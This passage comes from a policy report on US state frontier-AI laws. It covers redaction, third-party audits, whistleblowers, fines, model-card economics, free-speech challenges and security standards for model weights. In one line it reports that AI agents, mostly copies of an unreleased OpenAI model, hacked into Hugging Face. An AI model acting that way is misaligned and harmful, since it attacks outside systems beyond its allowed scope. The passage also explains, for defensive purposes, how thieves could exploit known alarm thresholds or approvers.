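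## Redaction, audits and penalties

A developer that publishes a full account of how it guards its model weights helps thieves plan, but if it keeps the account secret, outsiders cannot check whether it guards them at all. The state laws let developers redact sensitive parts of what they publish. Someone other than the public then has to see the redacted parts, and a company that breaks its commitments has to face a penalty large enough to deter it.

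### Which facts help a thief

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key has to be secret, and an army can change a key quickly. Engineers apply this principle to other security systems, because designs leak through suppliers, manuals and former staff, and replacing a design is slow.

Many of the measures in RAND's benchmarks still work when thieves know about them. Encryption protects a stolen drive even if the thief knows which method the company used. A low-capacity cable slows the theft of data whether or not the thief knows its limit. A dishonest engineer who knows that two people must approve every copy still has to find an accomplice.

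The principle does not apply where a defence depends on the attacker's ignorance. Suppose an alarm sounds when an account sends out more than 10 gigabytes in a day. A thief who knows the figure can send 9 gigabytes a day and steal a 500-gigabyte version of the model in eight weeks. A spy who knows which staff approve copies knows whom to bribe or threaten. A software flaw is useful to any attacker who reads about it before the company fixes it.

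A reasonable way to divide ten such facts would be to give each the widest audience that does not make theft much easier.

| Security fact | Widest audience | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers the company aims to stop | Public | Shows what the company does not claim to withstand |
| Main controls, such as encryption and two-person approval | Public | They work even when thieves know about them |
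| Hardware cap on data leaving each site | Public | A thief who knows the cap still cannot raise it |
| Who last tested the defences, when and with what access | Public | Shows whether anyone has tried to break the company's claims |
| Sites and cloud partners that hold weights | Regulator | Officials need the list in an emergency; thieves could use it to choose a target |
| A theft of weights | Regulator at once, public later | Early publicity could spoil an investigation |
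| Serious gaps and the dates for closing them | Regulator | Officials can enforce a deadline without the technical details |
| Alarm thresholds | Auditor | Thieves could stay below them |
| Names of staff who approve copies | Auditor | Spies could target them |
| Technical details of unpatched flaws | Auditor | Attackers could use them immediately |

The auditor sees more than the regulator because an auditor can read a document on the company's premises without taking a copy, whereas an agency that kept files on every developer's unpatched flaws would itself be an attractive target for attackers. But officials then have to trust the auditor's judgement on the most sensitive points.

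The hardware cap is the most debatable entry. A strict cap is safe to publish, but a company whose connection could leak the whole model in four hours has a security reason to hide that fact. Because the companies with the weakest defences generally have the best excuse for secrecy, a regulator should at least see the gaps and the deadlines.

### What developers may black out

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The wording in Illinois is nearly the same.

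A useful description of a redaction would identify the kind of fact removed. For example, a developer could write, "We have removed two sentences about when one person may approve a copy alone, because an attacker could imitate those conditions." Readers would learn that the two-person rule has an exception without thieves learning how to trigger it. The act does not make clear whether a note reading "removed for security reasons" would be enough, though readers would learn almost nothing from it. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), a law firm's guide, warns companies against redacting so much that their disclosures lose their value.

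A developer can avoid the redaction rules by being vague, because the rules apply only to text that it has written. If its framework says only that the company "limits access to weights", there is nothing to redact, so the company owes no explanation and has no fuller version to keep.

California also gives no official a routine right to read the unredacted text. The attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation or lawsuit, but would first need reason to suspect wrongdoing. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have required developers to give state officials unredacted protocols on request, according to ZwillGen.

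### False statements and confidential filings

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that two people will approve every copy of its weights. For six months, a manager has let engineers skip the second approval before product launches. Nobody has stolen the weights, and the published framework still looks sound.

If the company has publicly said that it follows its framework, that statement is false. SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements covers large developers' claims about their own compliance as well as claims about catastrophic risk. But the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Executives who did not know about the skipped approvals would rely on this exemption, and the dispute would be over whether they should have checked.

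The attorney general can more easily bring a case for failure to follow the framework, which is a separate violation that the good-faith exemption does not cover. The state still needs evidence from inside the company to prove either violation.

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The office must limit access to the summaries to staff who need them, and the public cannot obtain the summaries or the reports through a records request. Officials could catch a company that tells them one thing and the public another. They would probably not catch skipped approvals, because the company writes the summaries and the act gives the office no power to inspect.

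The summaries on internal use are important because unreleased models can cause harm. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, notes that most of the OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face in July were copies of an unreleased research model. He proposes that states share their confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Sharing would help officials spot a company that gives states different accounts, but it would also put more sensitive material in one place. SB 53 expressly lets officials pass incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but that clause does not mention the summaries.

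### Annual audits in Illinois

From 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the part of the state's act that covers frameworks, transparency reports, false statements and redactions. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days to do so. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, California and New York have no equivalent requirement. California's vetoed SB 1047 included annual audits, but SB 53 does not.

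The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company published under the act. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict notes and copies. These limits make sense for alarm thresholds and unpatched flaws, but they make it harder for an auditor to compare this year's defences with last year's.

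In a signed report, the auditor must:

- state whether the developer has substantially complied;
- describe material deviations and recommend improvements;
- assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough power;
- explain the method, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and to send the redacted copy to the state. If officials ask to see the report, the act gives them access "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so the legislature evidently expected officials to obtain some. But it gave them no clear right to do so, and the auditor may be the only outsider who reads the full findings.

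An auditor could probably find the skipped approvals by comparing records of copies with records of approvals. If 2% of copies lack a second approval and the auditor checks 50 at random, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. But if a thief's copy was the only one of 1,000 without a second approval, a sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including it. Sampling is therefore much better at finding repeated lapses than single events. Software could compare every record, but it would still miss a copy that the thief kept out of the records.

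Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts these audits with earlier laws that rely on developers' own documents. But developers still write the standard they are audited against, so a company that promises only passwords and annual training would pass the security part of the audit by providing them.

The legislature tried to protect the audit requirement from weaker federal rules. A developer may comply with a federal law instead of the Illinois act only if the state has designated that law as a substitute and the law requires equivalent independent audits.

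### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors but do not require frontier developers to hire one.

SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the agency recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The agency must also write procedures for suspending them, for reasons that include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and lapses in their own cybersecurity. Their cybersecurity matters because an auditor that has studied several laboratories' defences would be a valuable target for hackers.

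The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit from 2029 without registering. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor or refer the case to the attorney general. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run.

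Neither law would reveal the skipped approvals unless the company chose to hire an auditor. SB 813 offers a modest incentive to do so. A company sued over harm from its AI can cite an audit that followed a recognised standard, and the court must treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. That description is accurate, but the law does not require anyone to be assessed.

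### Who pays the auditor

The developer pays in both states, and neither state lets the payment depend on the findings. The rules on independence differ in other ways.

| | Illinois (SB 315) | California (SB 813 and AB 1405) |
|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, from 2028 | No |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer |
| Fee | Allowed, but not tied to the result | Verification organisations may charge reasonable market rates, not tied to the result |
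| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No interest or relationship likely to impair independence |
| Working for the developer afterwards | No rule | No seeking or accepting a job during the audit |

The Illinois wording is stricter but does not resolve the conflict of interest created by the auditor's fee. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to please the client, yet the act permits the fee and so can hardly treat it as a forbidden financial interest. The act also does not stop a developer from replacing an auditor who wrote a critical report, or specify whether a security company may audit a laboratory that buys its other services.

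An earlier version of California's AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The official digest of the final version mentions a ban only during the audit, so an auditor could apparently apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

Money can also influence an investigation when no fee is paid. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in credits for running AI models, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. The reliance on free credits shows that a non-profit may be unable to examine an incident of that size without help from the company it is examining, though it does not show that METR softened its findings.

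A state could choose the auditor itself and charge the developer. Auditors would then depend on the state for repeat work, which would remove their incentive to please the company. The state would need enough expertise to choose well. Illinois already has a way to collect the money, because it makes large developers pay their share of the cost of running the act.

### Employees who report

An engineer who saw colleagues skip the second approval could report it to the state long before an audit. The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 protects "covered employees", the staff who work on risk. Frontier developers may not stop them from making such a report or punish them for it. These employees can also report to a federal authority or to someone inside the company with the power to act.

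An employee who sues over retaliation, such as a dismissal, must show that reporting was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can also halt the retaliation while the case continues, and the order stays in force during an appeal.

Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who reports, and share reports with directors every quarter. A report does not go to any director or officer accused of wrongdoing in it. In the example, a report through this channel might make the company restore the second approval without any action by the state.

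A researcher whose job is training models may not be a covered employee under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law still protects reports of illegal conduct, including a developer's violation of its own framework. But if the framework didn't require a second approval, the researcher would be reporting a danger rather than a violation, and could have little protection. SB 53 also doesn't list journalists among the people to whom employees may safely speak, so it would not have protected the OpenAI staff who took their security complaints to Reuters.

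### Evaluators inside companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An annual auditor sees mainly records, but an evaluator who works in the building could see how staff behave in the week before a launch, when they are most tempted to skip an approval.

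The companies have promised this arrangement, but none of the three state laws requires it, so they can negotiate what the evaluators may see and publish, and can end their access. Evaluators who spend months with the same colleagues may also become reluctant to criticise them. Each evaluator is also another insider whom a spy could recruit. To check whether staff follow the approval rule, an evaluator needs the logs and the freedom to ask questions, but not access to the weights.

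### Enforcement so far

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, according to Fortune. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on indirect tests and its experts' judgement. It also acknowledged the framework's wording was ambiguous.

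The dispute shows how much a framework's wording matters. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and ran the tests that decided whether it applied. If its reading was honest and reasonable, OpenAI would have a good defence against a charge of making false statements, but not necessarily against a charge of failing to follow its framework, because the good-faith exemption does not cover that duty. A court would have to decide what the text meant, and SB 53 has no rule on whether to interpret an ambiguous framework against the company that wrote it.

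Only California's attorney general can bring such a case. The office told Fortune it could not confirm or deny any investigation, so an inquiry could begin and end without the public knowing.

The European Commission can request information from developers without accusing them of a violation. It requested details of their security in August 2026, the month it gained its enforcement powers. The Commission can fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, even if it finds no other violation. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53 to question a company whose framework looks vague.

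### Penalties for a company with $20 billion in revenue

The maximum fines differ by a factor of 600 for a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion.

| Jurisdiction | Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue | Time to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
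| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
| European Union | 3% of worldwide revenue, or $600 million | 3% | 11 days |

New York's legislature originally approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A fine of $30 million would be only 0.15% of this company's revenue.

Suppose a new model would raise the company's revenue by 5%, or $1 billion a year, so each week of delay costs about $19 million. If the company needed a week to finish the tests it promised in its framework, a $1 million fine would not justify the wait, even if the state were certain to impose it. A $600 million fine would justify the wait if the chance of paying it were above about 3%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the chance of a fine would have to be higher in practice, but the European penalty is large enough that it could change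 the decision.

The state penalties could multiply, because SB 53 sets its limit "per violation" without explaining how to count violations. The maximum would reach the European level if each of 600 unapproved copies of the weights were a violation, but it would stay at $1 million if six months of skipped approvals counted as a single failure to follow the framework.

Beyond any fine, a lawsuit by the state would attract press coverage and worry business customers, and it might force the company to hand over internal documents. These consequences probably deter a large developer more than the fine does. Their effect is weaker when the violation is technical or the public has stopped paying attention.

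Several of SB 53's duties, including the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, apply to every frontier developer, but its penalty clause covers only large ones. The main penalty clause in Illinois has the same limit. If the start-up Heron Labs published a false statement about its model's dangers, it would break the law but owe no civil penalty under either act. Other laws, such as those on unfair business practices, might apply. The EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher, so a provider with no revenue can still face a serious fine.

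### What California has yet to decide

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, identifies choices that California still has to make in implementing SB 53. These include which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort information about incidents.

The level of detail in a framework matters most for enforcement. An engineer can measure whether a connection exceeds 25 kilobits per second, but nobody can prove that a company broke a promise to "limit outgoing data". SB 53 does not expressly authorize any agency to set a minimum level of detail. Unless the legislature sets one, the state will have to issue guidance or rely on the attorney general to challenge frameworks that are too vague to count as descriptions.

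Singer and colleagues say SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the act better supports the critics. California receives documents and can sue, but no official has to check whether a company follows its framework, and the auditor laws of September 2026 did not change that. Singer and colleagues themselves conclude that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it gets enough information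 about serious incidents.

The state, the companies and any independent auditors are recruiting from the same small group of specialists. The Carnegie report discloses that one of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has gone to OpenAI. Auditors will therefore often know the people they are checking or hope to work with them later.

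## Whether model cards should be required by law

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish far more than any US state law demands, so the case for a legal duty has to show more than that model cards are useful. It rests on four premises:

1. Developers know things about severe risks that other people need to know.
2. Developers will not reliably publish this information unless the law makes them.
3. Someone can act on the information once it is public.
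4. Publication costs little compared with its benefits.

If all four are true, there is a good case for requiring publication by law. In the United States, such a law must also survive a free-speech challenge.

### What only developers know

Most outsiders can test only the released product, with its safeguards on. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that governments therefore face a dilemma. If they act before they have evidence, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, they leave the public exposed. Companies hold much of the evidence that would help governments decide.

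One objection to a legal requirement is that developers know less than it assumes. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), which proposes compulsory system cards, acknowledges that evaluation methods go out of date within months. It also says that people disagree about whether and when models could pose catastrophic risks.

But the premise requires only that developers know more than everyone else. If a company never tested whether its model can help people make biological weapons, the company knows this and its customers do not. The gap in knowledge is smaller for open-weight models because anyone can test them after release, but by then the developer cannot recall the weights.

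A card may also be the wrong way to close the gap. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) points out that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a dataset behind one of the first popular image generators. They found it because they could look inside the dataset. A card with a one-line description of the data would not have exposed it, so this example supports giving researchers access more than it supports cards.

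### Why the market might do the job without a law

Some economic theory suggests that companies will disclose information without being forced to, a process economists call "unravelling". Hotz and Xiao credit the argument to Grossman and Milgrom, who each published it in 1981.

Suppose five firms sell products of quality 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Buyers know the five qualities but not which firm has which, and they pay according to the quality they expect. Each firm can prove its quality for free or stay silent, but it cannot lie. If all five stay silent, buyers expect the average, 6. The firms at 8 and 10 can then earn more by disclosing. Once they do, buyers expect lower quality from the remaining silent firms, so the best of those has a reason to disclose too.

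| Firms still silent | Quality buyers expect of them | Firms that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 8 and 10 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 2, 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | None |

In theory, only the worst firm stays silent, so buyers can infer its quality and would learn nothing new from a law requiring disclosure. If the AI market worked this way, xAI would have published a model card with Grok 4 to keep customers from assuming the worst, but it released the model without one.

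*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviewed evidence from healthcare, education and finance and found that unravelling often does not happen. Model cards fail at least three of the conditions that unravelling requires.

**Readers cannot verify the claims in a model card.** Dranove and Jin count a seller's own statements as quality disclosure only if someone can check them independently, and they treat the rest as marketing. If a low-quality firm could claim to be high-quality without any risk of exposure, buyers would stop believing such claims, and a high-quality firm would gain nothing by telling the truth. An AI developer can also mislead readers without lying, by choosing tests on which its model does well.

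**Disclosure has a cost.** If disclosing cost each firm 2.5 units, the firms at 8 and 10 would still do it. The firm at 6 would keep 3.5 by disclosing but get 4 by staying silent, so three of the five would say nothing. For an AI developer, writing the card is probably the smaller part of the burden. Admitting to a dangerous capability can invite lawsuits, and a company that publishes good results this year will find it harder to explain its silence if next year's are bad.

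**People are too trusting when information is withheld.** *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this in a laboratory game. One player saw a number and chose whether to reveal it to another player, who had to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. Over 45 rounds, most guessers guessed too high when the number was hidden, and players with low numbers took advantage by hiding them. Guesses improved when the researchers told players how often people had revealed each number. The equivalent for AI would be a record of how often dangerous models came with a full card. Nobody can compile that record while only the developers know which models are dangerous.

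Even perfectly rational buyers might not get developers to disclose severe risks, because unravelling works only for qualities that buyers pay for. A business that wants a coding assistant loses nothing if the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen, and the people at risk from the pathogen are not party to the sale. This is the best reason to doubt that the market will produce such disclosure, and better verification would not solve the problem.

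Defenders of voluntary disclosure can reply that OpenAI and Anthropic published long cards before any law required them. This shows that reputation and business customers have some influence, but not enough to make Google publish on time or xAI publish a card with Grok 4. Anthropic also argued in its 2025 proposal that companies could withdraw voluntary disclosures as models become more powerful, which is when the public would need them most.

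A disclosure law can also discourage testing. Jin and colleagues cite theoretical work in which sellers avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can later demand the data. A law that only required developers to publish their findings would reward those that did not test. The law therefore has to require testing as well, which is a conduct duty. California partly does this by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks.

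### Who can act on a card

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that disclosure works when it becomes part of how people already make decisions. The information has to change what readers do, and companies have to notice and respond. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window meets both conditions, because diners see it while choosing where to eat and the owner notices when a poor grade loses customers.

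Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider oppose mandated disclosure in general, arguing in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that it usually fails because too many people have to do their part well. Legislators must pick the right facts, companies must explain them clearly, and ordinary people must read, understand and use them. Each new disclosure also competes with all the others for readers' attention.

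Their argument is convincing for most people who use a chatbot. Few will read a long system card, and fewer could judge whether a score on a virology test should worry them. It is less convincing for specialists. The Midas Project relied on OpenAI's published framework when it accused the company of breaking California's law, and Reed and colleagues used published reports to show which details about weapons tests were missing.

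Legislators can also act on disclosures that consumers ignore. US law made the rollover risk of cars public in 2000, and Dranove and Jin write that this helped bring about minimum performance standards in 2005. Anthropic similarly said in its 2025 proposal that system cards could help policymakers decide whether further regulation is needed.

xAI has challenged the value of disclosure in court. It is suing over AB 2013, a Californian law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data covering 12 topics, such as its sources and whether it includes personal information. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), xAI argued that it was "far from clear" that the information was "of any value to consumers at all". Judge Jesus Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could make use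 of it. But he accepted that further evidence might show that such high-level summaries are of limited use for important decisions.

xAI's objection is weak against a detailed card but much stronger against a minimal one. The ten-line report that Heron Labs could lawfully publish would be no use to a specialist, a legislator or a customer worried about severe risks. The premise that someone can act on the information therefore supports a law that specifies what developers must report about those risks, and the state laws specify little.

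### What it costs, and for whom

In its response to a draft of California's report on frontier AI, Anthropic wrote that transparency can be "low-cost, high-impact" when done thoughtfully. Some evidence suggests the cost is low. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted the training-data summaries that xAI is fighting "without apparent difficulty". But those summaries require no safety tests, so a good system card costs more.

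Suppose the extra testing and writing cost $5 million per model, about 1% of what Epoch AI estimates xAI spent on training Grok 4. The card would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a $1 billion catastrophe by half a percentage point. Nobody has measured whether cards reduce the risk by that much, or at all, so the claim that their benefits exceed their costs is plausible but unproven.

The Future of Privacy Forum reports that critics of SB 53 argued its requirements could burden developers and slow innovation. A fixed cost falls hardest on small companies, but the compute threshold already excludes most of them. At about $2 per chip-hour, training a model with 10^26 operations costs roughly $110 million. A model card that cost $5 million would add less than 5% to that, a noticeable expense but one a start-up could probably afford.

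Anthropic has consistently supported exemptions for smaller developers, and gave SB 53's treatment of them as one reason for endorsing the law. This weakens the suspicion that it wants rules to hold back start-ups. Anthropic still has something to gain, because a law based on its existing practice would require few changes from it and more from rivals that disclose less.

Defining "small" is the harder problem. In 2025, Anthropic suggested covering companies that reach about $100 million in annual revenue or spend about $1 billion a year on research or equipment. Unlike the state laws' revenue test, the spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that has no customers yet.

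### Box-ticking and a format that is still changing

A legal duty to publish model cards could make them worse. Once a statute lists what a card must contain, lawyers may advise a company to write nothing else, since the state could later call any extra sentence about catastrophic risk misleading. So far this has not happened at the two companies with the most detailed cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5.5 both appeared after SB 53 took effect, and both contain far more than it requires. But nine months is a short test, and these companies were the least likely to cut back.

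Legislators could prevent minimal reports by prescribing a model card's contents in detail, but they might fix the format too early. If a legislature had written the nine sections proposed by Mitchell and colleagues into law in 2019, developers would now have to report error rates for different groups of people but nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic made this objection to rigid government standards in its 2025 proposal.

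Loose wording lets developers publish empty reports, but tightening it keeps old tests in use. A reasonable compromise is for the statute to list the questions a report must answer and for an agency to update the testing methods. The questions could include which severe risks the developer tested for, how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities, who checked the results, and what result would have stopped the release. These questions would still make sense if every current benchmark became obsolete.

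Carmakers already work under such a scheme. They measure their own cars' fuel economy and report it to the US Environmental Protection Agency in a standard format, so buyers can compare models. AI has no measure of danger as widely accepted as miles per gallon, so an agency could standardise the questions that model cards answer, but not yet the scores. New York's new office has the power to attempt this through its rules.

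### When the US government can compel a company to speak

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies say things. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts apply to compelled disclosures, and the choice of test often decides the case.

| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
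|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws survive |
| *Central Hudson* | For commercial speech, such as information about a product for sale | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | For "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures in commercial speech | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws survive |

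Judges disagree about how far *Zauderer* extends. Some would limit it to laws that prevent consumers from being misled, because the Supreme Court has applied it only in that setting.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows how a reporting law can fail in court. California had required social media companies to report on how they moderated content, using categories the state chose, such as hate speech and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement. The judges suggested that a state could make a company publish its existing moderation policies, but this law went further by making companies address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics".

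Another Ninth Circuit decision is closer to the subject of model cards. It concerned a different California law, which required online services to report the risks their products posed to children and how they reduced those risks. The court blocked that requirement too, because it made businesses give opinions about what content was harmful.

By this reasoning, the basic items in SB 53's transparency report, such as a model's release date and languages, look safe. A safety framework resembles an existing policy, although the law also requires companies without a framework to write one. Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are more open to challenge because they require judgement about a disputed danger. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down mandatory cancer warnings about two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the risk.

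California could reasonably reply that SB 53 requires a company to summarise its own assessment, made by its own methods, and does not make it repeat the state's opinion. A company that finds no serious risk can say so. But the state chose which risks the company must discuss, and a court might see that as the same fault as in *X Corp.* The requirement to disclose this information, which best serves the law's purpose, is therefore the hardest to defend in court.

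### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

xAI sued over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague. On 4 March 2026 Judge Bernal refused to suspend enforcement while the case continued. He found that the law probably regulated commercial speech, because it helped people choose between AI models, and he applied the *Central Hudson* test. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" on free speech, but not that it was likely to win.

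xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Questions at a hearing are an unreliable guide to a ruling. As of 28 November the court had not published one, Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported.

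A broad ruling in the appeal could affect SB 53, even though the appeal does not concern that law. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, which could endanger the safety-reporting laws in all three states. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably threaten them less. Even if California wins, SB 53 will remain vulnerable, because a requirement to disclose facts about training data is easier to defend than a requirement to disclose judgements about catastrophic risk.

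At least one free-speech group, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting the state against xAI on this point. It argued that companies control access to information about how their systems work, and that transparency laws help people make informed choices as consumers and citizens (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises the brief). On this view, requiring companies to disclose facts serves the same purpose as protecting free speech, which is to inform the public.

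### Disclosure in place of limits

Other critics think that requiring model cards is too weak a measure. If the law required only disclosure, a developer could state honestly in the card that its model gives dangerous help with weapons, release the model the same day, and still comply. These critics fear that legislators will pass such a law, think they have dealt with the problem, and put off setting limits.

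California's record partly supports them. SB 53 dropped the main conduct duties in SB 1047. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, then rewrote the act to follow California's approach. But Governor Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, so SB 53 did not displace a stricter law that was about to take effect.

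Many supporters of disclosure agree that it is only a start. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which opposes xAI's suit, told Transformer that transparency is "the floor for AI governance, not the ceiling". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which considers SB 53 inadequate, also opposes the suit. In October 2026 the group proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

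Anthropic's position has moved in the same direction. Its 2025 proposal relied mainly on publication, company self-certification and a ban on false statements. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) wrote that transparency alone "is not sufficient" and that self-assessment "is not enough". It proposed that independent evaluators see unredacted reports and publish their own reviews. It also proposed that there ultimately be a way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, but left open whether an agency should do this directly or have to go to court.

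The history of other industries also supports combining the two kinds of duty. Whitmer and Rashkovich cite thalidomide, a drug that caused thousands of birth defects, to show why disclosure laws are needed. But by their account, Congress responded by requiring drug companies both to disclose side effects and to prove that their drugs were safe and effective before selling them.

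## Whether law should set a security standard, and which government should set it

A law that only requires disclosure lets a company guard its weights poorly as long as it admits this. The argument for requiring a minimum level of security is that a theft would hurt people who have no say in how much the company spends on preventing it.

### The argument from harm to others

In a hypothetical case, the theft of a model's weights would cost the company $2 billion and the public $50 billion. The company could cut the chance of a theft from 10% to 4% by spending $1 billion on security.

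| Invented figures, in billions of dollars | Company | Public | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if a theft happens | 2 | 50 | 52 |
| Expected loss at a 10% chance | 0.20 | 5.00 | 5.20 |
| Expected loss at a 4% chance | 0.08 | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Gain from the extra security | 0.12 | 3.00 | 3.12 |
| Cost of the extra security | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The company would spend $1 billion to save itself $0.12 billion, so it declines. Society as a whole would gain $3.12 billion, about three times the cost. Economists call the public's share of the loss an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the decision. Governments stop factories from polluting rivers for the same reason.

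The argument has three premises: a theft would greatly harm the public, companies spend too little to prevent it, and regulators can name measures that work. The invented figures show how much weaker each premise could be before the argument fails, but they are not evidence that any of the premises is true.

### How much harm a theft would do

If the other numbers stay the same, the extra security is worth its cost as long as a theft would cause the public more than about $14.7 billion in harm. The $50 billion figure could therefore be three times too high without changing the conclusion.

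The main reason to doubt the premise is that free models may be close behind the stolen one. The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* reports that Representative Andrew Garbarino, chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, claimed in June 2026 that China was "months, if not now weeks" from matching American frontier models. That is a politician's estimate, but the intelligence services of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also warned that month that models capable of serious hacking were only months from being widely available.

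If the $50 billion of harm would build up evenly over a year, the theft accounts for only the harm that occurs before anyone can download an equally capable model for free. That harm is $25 billion if the free model arrives after six months, which is enough to make the security worth buying, but only $12.5 billion if it arrives after three months, which is not enough.

But the harm would probably be greatest in the first months. Anthropic initially gave its Mythos model only to selected partners, so that they could repair software before attackers had similar tools. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser this way. A thief with the same model in those weeks could have looked for the same flaws before they were fixed.

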